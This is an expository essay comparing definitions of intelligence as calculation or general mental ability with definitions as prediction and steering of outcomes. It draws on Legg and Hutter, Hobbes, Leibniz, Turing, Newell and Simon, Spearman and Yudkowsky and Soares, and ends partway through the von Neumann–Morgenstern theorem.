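# Intelligence as calculation or as predicting and steering outcomes

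## What the two definitions say

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the everyday word "intelligence" without agreeing on what it means. According to *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, an encyclopedia article, psychologists have had little success in finding a definition much more precise than the layman's understanding. Two definitions are common. In the first, which this report calls the calculation definition, intelligence is the capacity to calculate or, more broadly, to carry out mental operations such as reasoning. In the second, the prediction-and-steering definition, it is the ability to predict what could happen and to choose the actions that make a wanted outcome likely.

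To decide whether something is intelligent, someone who accepts the calculation definition looks at the operations in a head or a machine, while someone who accepts the prediction-and-steering definition looks at the results, meaning how well the thing anticipates events and how reliably it achieves its goals.

### Who holds them

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence for years. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from people working on AI.

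The definition closest to literal calculation comes from the *Columbia Encyclopedia*, which describes intelligence as "the general mental ability involved in calculating, reasoning, perceiving relationships and analogies", and adds learning, memory, language, classifying, generalizing and adjusting to new situations. None of the other 70 definitions uses the word "calculating", so they give little support to the idea that intelligence is doing sums. Many do support the wider view. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who turned Alfred Binet's French test into the Stanford-Binet, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Another psychologist, Haggerty, simply listed mental operations, from sensation and perception to judgement and reasoning.

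J. P. Das, also a psychologist, takes the other side, defining intelligence as "the ability to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view". In Psychologs' *Exclusive Interview with Prof. Jagannath Prasad Das (JP Das)*, he explained that planning covers generating, selecting and carrying out plans, and that he would also include decision-making. James Albus came to a similar view from robotics. His *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991) defines intelligence as the ability to "act appropriately in an uncertain environment", where appropriate action is whatever raises the probability of success. Success means reaching subgoals that serve an ultimate goal. For Albus, that goal comes from outside the system, from designers and operators for a machine and from natural selection for an animal.

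Legg and Hutter's sentence is the best known of the three: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an agent is anything that receives perceptions from its surroundings and sends actions back. Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into a formula.

Steering is easy to find in these definitions. The word "prediction" appears in none of the 71, so readers have to infer the idea from phrases such as Albus's "probability of success". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, explicitly pair the two in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

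The wording of the definitions in the collection varies by profession. Nine of the 18 definitions from dictionaries and groups contain "reason" or "reasoning", and none contains "goal". Among the 18 from AI researchers, nine contain "goal" and none contains "reason". Word counts are a rough measure, though, and many definitions include both ideas. A statement that 52 experts signed lists planning alongside reasoning, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Other definitions include neither idea, such as W. F. Dearborn's, the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and Edwin Boring's, whatever intelligence tests measure.

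The two definitions are extremes, and views of intelligence often mix them, but the disagreement is real and older than the electronic computer. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed a symposium on the nature of intelligence, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Thorndike proposed "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact", which leans towards results. Terman wanted to look at mental functions instead. He remarked that a "moron", then a technical term, may steer an automobile about as well as an intellectual genius, and that the genius pulls far ahead only in things like distilling meanings. He also thought it was a mistake to condemn an intelligence test because its scores correlate poorly with success as a mill hand or a streetcar driver.

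Someone who defines intelligence as steering outcomes can reject that verdict, because keeping a car on the road is one narrow task and Legg and Hutter's definition requires success across a wide range of tasks. But Terman clearly did not think that intelligence should be measured by just any kind of practical success.

Nobody has settled the matter since. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases its definition on the ability to generate new entities from given ones, and treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one facet of that ability. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up criteria for choosing between definitions.

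### Three readings of "calculation"

To calculate is to get an output from an input by fixed rules. This can be read broadly or narrowly, and people who argue about defining intelligence as calculation often have different readings in mind.

The narrowest is arithmetic, which has a long history in mental testing. Binet's test of 1905 had children count coins, L. L. Thurstone made facility with numbers one of his seven primary mental abilities, and the Wechsler scale for adults includes basic arithmetic. Thorndike called multiplying two-place numbers in one's head an "undoubtedly intellectual task". Legg and Hutter go further and write that people once regarded numerical computation as a defining hallmark of human intelligence. Still, no entry in the collection equates intelligence with skill at arithmetic, which is a much stronger claim than treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence by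 including it among many other tasks on a test.

A broader reading includes any computation that follows rules, with or without numbers, such as putting names in alphabetical order or checking a proof line by line. The psychologist J. P. Guilford came close to this when he described intelligence as "performing an operation on a specific type of content to produce a particular product". Legg and Hutter quote the philosopher John Haugeland making a similar claim, that natural intelligence, described abstractly enough, should be explainable by the same kind of theory that explains an advanced computer. If he is right, a brain computes too, and the difference between a person and an adding machine is which computations they perform and how those computations fit together.

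On the broadest reading, intelligence is mental ability in general. The *Columbia Encyclopedia* opens with this meaning before it mentions calculating, and the 52 experts call intelligence "a very general mental capability". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer a common factor from these correlations, called general mental ability or *g*. Some define intelligence as *g*. On this broad reading, calculating is one of many activities that show the ability.

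An argument can succeed against one of these readings without affecting the others. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any human being, which is awkward for anyone who equates intelligence with arithmetic. It isn't a problem for *g*, because the calculator cannot attempt most of the tests from which psychologists infer *g*. Someone who thinks of intelligence as computation can reply that only some computations, or some organised bodies of them, count as intelligence. Much of the dispute over the calculation definition comes from people arguing against the arithmetic reading and claiming to have refuted all three.

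### Prediction, steering and goals

Suppose a woman has 35 minutes to reach the station before her train leaves. The ring road normally takes 20 minutes, but she thinks there is a one in four chance of a traffic jam, which would make it 50. The back road reliably takes 30. These estimates are predictions because they assign probabilities to what she will observe, including the results of each action she might take. Her goal is to catch the train, so she takes the back road, which will almost certainly get her there in time, rather than the ring road, which has a three in four chance. When she finds a bridge closed, she works her way round it. Choosing the back road and getting round the bridge are both steering, which means acting to make outcomes ranked higher by some goal more likely.

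If she had no train to catch and wanted only to spend as little time driving as possible, she should take the ring road, which takes 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 50 = 27.5 minutes on average, less than the other route's 30. Her predictions are the same, but the right action has changed because her goal has. One can write a goal as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that shows how they trade off. With a train to catch, hers might give 1 to arriving in time and 0 to arriving late; without one, it might subtract a point for every minute of driving.

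Yudkowsky and Soares strongly emphasize this difference. Two minds that start from the same information tend to converge in their predictions as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to check the predictions against. Getting better at steering doesn't bring the same convergence, since two minds may both be excellent at it and pursue quite different outcomes. Their example is two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war who want opposite results.

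Other people explain the two terms more loosely. *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025), a newspaper column about the book, illustrates prediction with our confidence that the sun will rise in the east, and steering with following directions from one place to another. The second illustration is weak because whoever wrote the directions has already done most of the steering.

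The two definitions also differ in how they treat the woman's choice of road. She could do the sum, or she could go by a feeling that the ring road is risky at this hour. On the calculation definition, at least in its narrower readings, working out the 27.5 is itself the exercise of intelligence. On the prediction-and-steering definition, the sum is one way of getting onto the right road, and a hunch that proved as reliable over many journeys would count just as much. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has to mutter numbers to predict, and that a wordless expectation is also a prediction.

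They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn another kind of energy into motion. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the same website, they use the word "intelligence" for capabilities rather than for any particular inner process that produces them. LessWrong's *Intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about rationality, adds two requirements. The agent must achieve an outcome within its small set of desired outcomes while using few resources, and it must be able to do so in many domains.

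### What counts as a counterexample

People usually test a definition on examples, and an example can count against it in more than one way. A condition is sufficient for intelligence if everything that meets it is intelligent, and necessary if everything intelligent meets it. A complete definition has to give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is then intelligent, since it seems to contain a great deal of knowledge. If it is not, possessing knowledge is not sufficient for intelligence. Knowledge could still be necessary, and Legg and Hutter allow that an agent may have to know many things to do well in some environments. Albus states necessary conditions when he writes that intelligence requires "at a minimum" the abilities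 to sense the environment, make decisions and control action. A counterexample to his claim would be something intelligent that lacks one of these abilities.

Defining intelligence as both predicting and steering outcomes gives critics more to object to. Something might predict without steering or steer without predicting, and the definition's defenders then have to decide whether one ability is enough to count as intelligence.

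Intelligence can also be treated as either a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats it as a yes-or-no property, separating intelligent systems from merely instinctive ones mainly by whether the way they solve problems changes over time. Albus treats it as a matter of degree, on a scale from an insect to an Einstein. This mostly matches everyday usage, since we readily call one person more intelligent than another. Albus also holds that a creature can behave intelligently by instinct without having learned anything, so he and Wang would classify many insects differently.

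Whether intelligence is yes-or-no or a matter of degree changes what an example can prove. If it is yes-or-no, one clear counterexample refutes a definition. If it comes in degrees, a defender can place an unpromising object at the very bottom of the scale without weakening the definition much, and critics have a stronger objection if the definition ranks a dull thing above a clever one. Defenders of both definitions can rank unpromising objects this low, because skill at calculation and skill at steering both come in degrees.

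Six cases put pressure on the two definitions at different points.

- A pocket calculator returns the right answer to any sum that someone keys into it.
- A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A chess program searches through possible continuations of a game and plays the move that it rates highest.
- A calculating prodigy multiplies long numbers mentally at a speed that few other people can approach.
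- A forecaster who never acts gives accurate probabilities for future events and does nothing about any of them.
- A person planning a journey weighs up routes, costs and likely delays, picks one, and changes the plan when something goes wrong.

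## The case for calculation and mental ability

Two traditions support defining intelligence by what happens inside a head or a machine. Philosophers, and later computer scientists, tried to show that reasoning is a kind of calculation. Psychologists tried to show that people's scores on mental tests depend on a general ability. The traditions developed more or less separately, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

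### Reasoning as reckoning

In *Of Reason and Science*, the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes claimed that reasoning is nothing but adding and subtracting, and not only of numbers. Geometers add lines and angles. Lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right and wrong in someone's conduct. Logicians add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a demonstration. On this account, we get "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is a man" and "men are mortal" much as we get 5 from 2 and 3.

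Hobbes's comparison of reasoning to adding and subtracting is hard to defend literally, because the parts of a syllogism are not quantities. It works better as a point about method. A householder who totals his bills without checking the sum on each has to trust every accountant, and Hobbes thought the same of someone who takes conclusions from books without going back to the definitions.

Hobbes was defining reason, though, and he didn't think a capable mind consisted only of reason. He wrote that people also reckon without words when they see one thing and conjecture what is likely to follow. He called skill at this prudence, said it comes from experience, and thought people with only prudence were better off than people who reason from false rules. He also valued science because someone who knows how causes work can bring about the effects he wants. So he prized reckoning partly because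 it helps with predicting and steering.

Hobbes saw no natural way to settle a dispute over an account, so the two sides had to agree on an arbitrator or come to blows. Leibniz, in *The True Method*, a manuscript probably from 1677, hoped that a better notation would make the arbitrator unnecessary. He pointed out that people check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by working on the numerals, for example by casting out nines, rather than by laying out 365 piles of stones. Repeatedly adding the digits of 1,677 and 365 until each is reduced to a single digit gives 3 and 5. Their product, 15, reduces to 6, and so does 612,105. The check misses some mistakes, such as two swapped digits, but it needs only ink and paper.

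Leibniz argued that if people had symbols that expressed all their thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, they could test any reasoning by calculation. He would tell anyone who doubted him, "Let us calculate, sir." But he always added that reasoning can only work from the information given, so experience has to come first. When there were too few facts for certainty, the calculation would still find what was most probable.

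In *The Logic of Leibniz*, the French philosopher Louis Couturat (2012) explains that Leibniz regarded arithmetic and algebra as mere samples of this larger system. Its rules would be mechanical, so that people could follow them out of habit instead of racking their brains. If Leibniz had finished his language, a dull but careful clerk could have reached the same conclusions as a genius, which is a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with following such rules. The clever part would have been inventing the symbols. Leibniz seems to have agreed, since, according to Couturat, he credited his own advances in mathematics to finding the right ones.

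### Turing's universal machine

Neither man had an exact definition of calculation. Alan Turing gave one in 1936, while studying whether a mechanical procedure could determine the truth or falsehood of any mathematical statement.

As the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025) explains, Turing imagined a machine that follows a finite set of rules to read, write and erase symbols on an endless tape, much as human "computers" once worked through long calculations on paper. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, and specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

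A machine can add 1 to a number in binary notation by following a few simple rules. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one place left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it turns the last two digits into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). The rules describe only marks and movements, not numbers. With longer lists of similar rules, a machine could put names in alphabetical order or check a proof.

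Turing then used the fact that a machine's rules can themselves be written as symbols on a tape. He designed a universal machine that reads another machine's rules from its tape, finds the rule that applies and carries it out on that machine's data. Replacing the adding machine's rules on the tape with a sorting machine's makes the universal machine sort instead of add. One fixed mechanism can therefore perform any calculation that any machine of this kind can.

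Turing couldn't prove that his system covers every procedure people would call following rules, because the everyday idea has no exact boundary. The best evidence that it does is that the logicians Emil Post and Alonzo Church started from quite different notions and arrived at systems equivalent to his. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, recall this history in their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975).

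Turing also proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. From this he showed that the answer to his original question was no. Calculation therefore cannot settle every question even in mathematics, contrary to Leibniz's hope. But this is no evidence that people reason by some other means, since nobody has shown that people can settle all such questions either.

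After Turing, "calculation" could mean any procedure that someone can write down as rules, whether a clerk, a set of cogs or a silicon chip carries it out. This helps the calculation definition by extending it beyond arithmetic, but it also makes the definition far too broad. It now includes things nobody would call intelligent, such as a machine that prints the same digit forever.

### Symbols and intelligent action

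Newell and Simon tried to say which kind of calculating machine could be intelligent. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores patterns, combines them into larger structures, and has processes to create, change, copy and destroy those structures. Unlike the bare marks on Turing's tape, these structures can designate processes that the system can carry out. They can also designate objects, which means that the system can use a structure to affect an object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. A route planner has a symbol for the ring road in this sense if its entry for the road changes with the traffic and its choice of route depends on the entry.

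Newell and Simon hypothesised that a symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They did not claim that every symbol system is intelligent, so the existence of an unintelligent one doesn't refute their hypothesis.

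Their main evidence for sufficiency was programs that played chess, proved theorems and solved puzzles. For necessity, they relied mainly on the work of psychologists who had recorded people thinking aloud over a problem and then written programs that modelled what those people did. They also counted the lack of a comparably specific rival theory in their favour.

However, Newell and Simon measured a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends in the face of variations, difficulties and complexities", which is close to Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in many environments. Their "general intelligent action" is behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings. They claimed that symbol processing produces this behaviour, but they did not define intelligence as symbol processing. They insisted that the claim was empirical and might be false,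 which it could not be if "intelligent" simply meant "processes symbols".

A defender of the calculation definition can build on Newell and Simon's work. People first identified water as something clear, wet and drinkable, and chemists later defined it by its composition, because the composition explained those properties. If symbol processing explains intelligent behaviour, perhaps intelligence should be defined as symbol processing in the same way. This is probably the best argument for putting calculation into the definition, but it requires a single kind of mechanism behind all intelligent behaviour. Newell and Simon thought that no one elementary thing accounted for intelligence in all its forms, although they thought that symbols were always required.

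The evidence for that requirement is weaker now. Agüera y Arcas argues that today's neural networks and brains can both reason, although neither works by manipulating explicit symbols. A defender can reply that a neural network still calculates in Turing's sense, because it does an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. That's true, but the defender has then given up the specific hypothesis, which was about symbols that stand for things, for a notion of calculation that also covers the machine that prints one digit forever.

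More calculation does not mean more intelligence either. Newell and Simon illustrate this with a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. This reasoning takes hardly any calculation, and Newell and Simon would consider a system that found it highly intelligent. In their view, a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search, so the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence.

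They were less sound on chess itself, where they thought brute-force search was unpromising. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, partly by searching about 200 million positions a second. People who define intelligence by inner workings tend to be more reluctant to call brute-force search intelligent than people who define intelligence by results.

### General mental ability

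Psychologists instead compared people's scores on mental tests. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single common factor, now called *g*, explains why scores on different tests correlate.

An invented example shows how the inference works. Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, pattern completion and number series. Vocabulary and patterns correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and number series at 0.48, and patterns and number series at 0.42, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Assume each score depends on one common factor and something specific to that test. The correlation between two tests then equals the product of their separate correlations with the factor. The square of vocabulary's correlation with the factor is therefore 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which makes the correlation 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for patterns and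 0.6 for number series. A psychologist can then estimate someone's *g* from a weighted sum of their scores, with vocabulary weighted most heavily.

Three tests can hardly disprove the assumption, because one can usually find three numbers that fit three correlations. Adding a fourth test makes it easier to disprove. If the fourth test correlates at 0.40 with vocabulary, its correlation with the factor must be 0.5, so it should correlate at 0.35 with patterns and 0.30 with number series. The correlations in real scores could easily be different.

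Even a perfect fit would not prove that *g* is one thing in the brain. Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that much the same pattern can appear without any general factor if each test draws on a different sample of many small, independent abilities and the samples overlap. *g* is also limited as a general definition of intelligence because it summarises differences between people, and the same tests may not correlate in the same way among octopuses or computers.

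Many psychologists nonetheless treat general ability as real and important. The best-known statement of this view is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, which Linda Gottfredson drafted and the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1994 with 52 signatories. The journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. Its definition of intelligence includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The signatories deny that intelligence is merely book learning or a knack for tests, and say that it reflects a broader capability for making sense of one's surroundings or "figuring out" what to do. They say that intelligence tests measure it well and all measure the same thing, whether they use words, numbers or shapes. They also admit that scientists understand little about the brain processes behind it. This admission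 is significant because the definition is supposed to describe something inside the head, while psychologists infer that capacity from test answers, which are themselves outcomes.

The definition had considerable support among the researchers Gottfredson approached, but the signatures are not a survey of the field. She wrote the draft, chose whom to ask and gave them no chance to revise it. Of the 131 academics she invited, 100 answered in time, and 48 of those declined to sign. Only seven of the 48 said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, while 11 said they didn't know enough to tell and four objected to the idea of general intelligence. Gottfredson was responding to the quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, and much of the statement concerns average differences between racial groups. Those passages are far more contentious than the definition,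 which doesn't depend on them.

### Luck, wealth and strength

Defining intelligence as an inner capacity distinguishes it from other things that help people get what they want. People are not more intelligent because they win the lottery, inherit enough money to pay others to solve their problems, or are strong enough to drag away a fallen tree that would stop someone weaker.

Defining intelligence as mental ability also lets researchers discover how closely it is related to outcomes in life. Gottfredson's signatories report that IQ is strongly related to how people do in education and military training, moderately to social competence and only modestly to obeying the law. They also report that a high IQ matters more as jobs become more complex, but doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving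 whatever one wants in life, within one's social and cultural setting. If intelligence is defined that way, it follows from the definition that intelligent people tend to achieve what they want.

But a steering theorist can define intelligence as an *ability* to achieve goals, rather than as success. Abilities, she can say, show up over many attempts, in which luck tends to even out. Newell and Simon make the same distinction when they write that if the solutions to a problem are scattered entirely at random, no system can be more intelligent than another at finding them, though one may have better luck. To separate intelligence from wealth and strength, the theorist can use Legg and Hutter's theory, in which an agent only receives perceptions and sends out actions. She can then count its muscles and bank balance as part of its surroundings and compare agents that are equally well supplied.

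This answers most of the argument, which counts against defining intelligence as success but not against defining it as the ability to succeed. It doesn't settle where the agent stops and its equipment begins. A quick memory is presumably part of the agent and a notebook isn't, but the idea of achieving goals gives no reason to draw the line there. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" is one attempt to draw it. The calculation definition can't easily solve the problem by counting only mental operations, because Turing's human computers kept most of what they needed to remember on paper.

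### Motivation

Legg and Hutter also quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who wrote that psychologists measuring intelligence "try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry" and similar traits. Matrix puzzles, in which a child picks the missing piece of a grid of patterns, illustrate his point. Suppose a girl solves every puzzle, although they bore her and she gains nothing she wants by solving them. She has still plainly shown intelligence. The boy beside her could solve them just as easily, but he looks out of the window and scores zero. He has achieved less than she has, but he is no less intelligent.

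Steering theorists can account for both children by saying that ability means what an agent would achieve if it tried. A swimmer sitting on a bench can still swim, and the boy would solve the puzzles if he cared to. The girl has shown what she can do when someone sets her a goal, whatever made her go through with it. The children would be serious counterexamples if steering theorists instead measured intelligence by the goals that people actually reach.

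The reply works, but the steering theorist concedes a good deal by making it. To work out what the boy would do if he tried, one has to imagine changing only his motivation. The capacity that stays the same is one he can have without using, and it is what Burt was trying to measure. The steering theorist and Burt then agree that intelligence is a capacity, and disagree only about what it is a capacity for. Burt also has to rely on what a child would do if he tried, since an examiner sees only the answers the child actually gives.

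It isn't always clear what trying includes. Some people do worse in an examination the more they care about it. If a man makes excellent plans and never starts on any of them, Burt would presumably call him intelligent and idle. A steering theorist could agree, or could say that getting oneself to act is part of steering and that he is bad at it. Not all psychologists side with Burt. Stoddard's definition, in Legg and Hutter's collection, includes keeping up difficult activities that demand "a concentration of energy and a resistance to emotional forces". Hobbes thought that reason was neither inborn nor gained by experience alone, but attained by industry, first in choosing names well and then in learning an orderly method. Even if an examiner could remove every effect of effort on the day of the test, the score would still reflect earlier effort.

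So Burt's argument is a good reason to define intelligence by what someone can do rather than by what she has done, but it gives no reason to think of that ability as calculating rather than steering.

### Testing without knowing someone's goals

Defining intelligence as mental ability is convenient because it lets psychologists compare people whose ambitions have nothing in common. A psychologist can give the same test to a future actress and a future basketball player without asking what either wants from life. Under Sternberg's definition, the psychologist would first have to know each person's goals to judge how well they are doing.

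However, the test also depends on a goal, because the examiner has to assume that people taking it are trying to find the answers that count as correct. A researcher who defines intelligence as steering outcomes can set a goal too. She can ask people to get out of a maze, run an imaginary business or plan a journey with several connections, and score them on how well they do it. These tests might take longer and cost more than a page of puzzles, but she wouldn't need to know anyone's private ambitions.

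Goals become harder to ignore when nobody has set a task. Imagine an uncle who loses at chess to his young niece because he wants her to keep playing. From the moves alone he looks like a weak player, but someone who knows his aim can see that he is steering the game with some skill, since losing convincingly to a beginner takes care. An observer who didn't know his aim would underrate his reasoning ability as badly as his skill at steering.

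## The case for prediction and steering

People who define intelligence as prediction and steering usually begin with what thinking is good for. A creature that can foresee the results of its actions can choose a good action without first suffering the consequences of bad ones. Psychologists, engineers, economists and AI researchers have contributed to this view, and several treated calculation as part of predicting and steering.

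### From Craik to Yudkowsky and Soares

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought. An engineer, for example, can predict whether a bridge will carry a train before anyone builds it. She represents the loads and girders as numbers, derives other numbers from them, and translates the results back into a claim about the bridge. This is cheaper and quicker than building the bridge to see whether it collapses, and gives her much the same answer.

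Machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies to produce a result that rose and fell almost exactly as the water did. Craik concluded that a model doesn't have to resemble the thing it models, as long as it works the same way in the respects that matter. He suspected that brains contain such models. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to dangers before they arrived. The philosopher Karl Popper later described the advantage as letting our hypotheses die instead of us.

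Craik proposed a hypothesis about thought, not a definition of intelligence, and he admitted that the anatomical evidence for it was scanty. His hypothesis also doesn't support a contrast between prediction and calculation. He listed calculating machines among his examples and used the word "calculation" for the step between turning events into symbols and turning symbols back into events. On his account, those two conversions make a calculation useful by connecting it to the world.

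Nearly fifty years later, Albus worked the idea into a design for robots. One part of the system proposes plans. A world model, an internal structure from which the system can derive what its actions would lead to, predicts the result of each plan. Another part evaluates the costs, risks and benefits of those results. The system then carries out the plan with the highest rating, monitors its progress and changes it if necessary. Albus wrote that a control theorist might call intelligence a knowledgeable "helmsman of behavior".

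Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion plans of ten steps and 10<sup>100</sup> plans of a hundred steps. Albus addressed this by stacking planners in layers. If a planner at the top chooses ten subgoals and ten planners below it each find ten steps towards one of them, they have to consider 11 × 10<sup>10</sup> plans in total, far fewer than 10<sup>100</sup>. But the system may miss the best plan if that plan doesn't pass through any of the subgoals that the top planner considered.

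Albus also argued from evolution that a brain is first and foremost a control system. All brains, even those of the tiniest insects, control behaviour, while only the most recent and highly developed ones show any sign of abstract thought. This is a good reason to think that steering came first, but it doesn't show that "intelligence" should mean steering. Similarly, we don't define manual skill as skill at climbing, even though our hands evolved from those of ancestors who gripped branches.

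Meanwhile, some AI researchers took from statistics the idea that reasoning well means obeying the laws of probability, and from economics the idea that a rational agent also has preferences and acts on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to act successfully, which means choosing actions likely to achieve one's objectives. In his view, thinking correctly and learning quickly matter because they make successful action possible.

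Russell recalls that AI researchers used to define intelligence more narrowly, calling a program intelligent if it produced a plan guaranteed to reach its goal. Outside of puzzles, no plan is guaranteed to work, and goals have to be traded off against each other. A traveler, for example, wants to reach a destination but also to survive the trip. The economists' definition handles both problems by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.

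On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares take up an old idea, call its two halves prediction and steering, and give reasons for distinguishing them.

### Three ways to the airport

In the simplest form of prediction and steering, the agent lists the actions open to her, predicts what each would lead to, ranks those outcomes by how well they meet her goal, and chooses the action with the best prospects.

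A description of intelligence as prediction and steering has to include a ranking of which outcomes the agent wants, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose a woman expects to miss her flight and then dawdles over breakfast, which helps make her prediction come true. She has steered badly if she wants to catch the flight, but rather well if she is dreading the trip and hopes to miss it. If intelligence were only the ability to predict futures and choose actions that make them likely, she would have done very well in either case.

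Suppose three travellers want to catch the same flight. The train gets people to the airport in time with probability 0.9, the taxi with probability 0.7 and the bus with probability 0.4. Asha knows these figures and takes the train, so her chance of arriving in time is 0.9. Ben also knows them but picks one of the three at random, so his chance is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Carl uses an out-of-date timetable. He makes no arithmetical errors, but he concludes that the bus is best and takes it, so his chance is 0.4.

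Ben gains nothing from his accurate forecasts, because someone who knew nothing about the routes and drew lots would do equally well. Carl would have done better by drawing lots, because his arithmetic, though perfect, reliably takes him to the wrong bus stop.

This is a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with arithmetic. It is much less of a problem for someone who defines intelligence as mental ability in general, because she can say that reasoning includes checking whether a timetable is still valid, and that Carl did this badly.

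Carl may not be to blame, though. If the bus company had just published the wrong timetable, a brilliant stranger would have taken the bus too, while a dull local who had taken the train every week for years would have made the flight. Albus counts the information stored in a system's memory towards its degree of intelligence, so he might have to give the local some credit. Legg and Hutter ask for success in a wide range of environments, which favours the stranger because her reasoning would be useful in cities other than the local's own. Their definition is closer to everyday usage, which distinguishes knowing a town well from being clever.

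Ranking the routes correctly is not always enough either. Suppose that catching the flight is worth £100 to Asha, and that the train costs £30, the taxi £45 and the bus £5. On average the train is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = £60 to her, the bus £35 and the taxi £25, so she still takes the train. If she had put the chances at 0.6 for the train, 0.5 for the taxi and 0.4 for the bus, her ranking would have been correct, but she would have taken the bus, because the train would have seemed worth only £30 and the bus still £35. So it helps to define prediction as assigning probabilities rather than as picking the most likely result.

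### Why split the work in two?

Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because one can score a forecast against the facts alone, but scoring steering also requires knowing which outcome was wanted. They could instead have defined intelligence as skill at getting wanted outcomes and treated prediction as a means to that end. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey of how AI researchers use the economists' idea of rationality, makes a similar division by treating both inference and choice as central to thinking.

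They use Aesop's fox to show the harm in mixing prediction and steering. The fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and declares that they were probably sour. The height of the vine is no evidence about the taste of the grapes, so he has let a failure of steering change a prediction. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for a small fee, and the fox refuses because he now thinks they are sour. Refusing to pay makes sense only if he never wanted the grapes, and in that case he had no reason to wear himself out jumping.

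Almost any behaviour can look like good steering if one adds enough to the list of things the agent wants. For example, one could defend the fox by saying that he values his peace of mind, and that believing the grapes are sour protects it. Yudkowsky and Soares guard against this by saying in a footnote that no *simple* utility function that stays the same over time fits what the fox does, but they don't say how simple the function has to be.

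### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Their main formal support is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and it applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
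- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

If she meets all four, there is a utility function *u* that gives each outcome a number, and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

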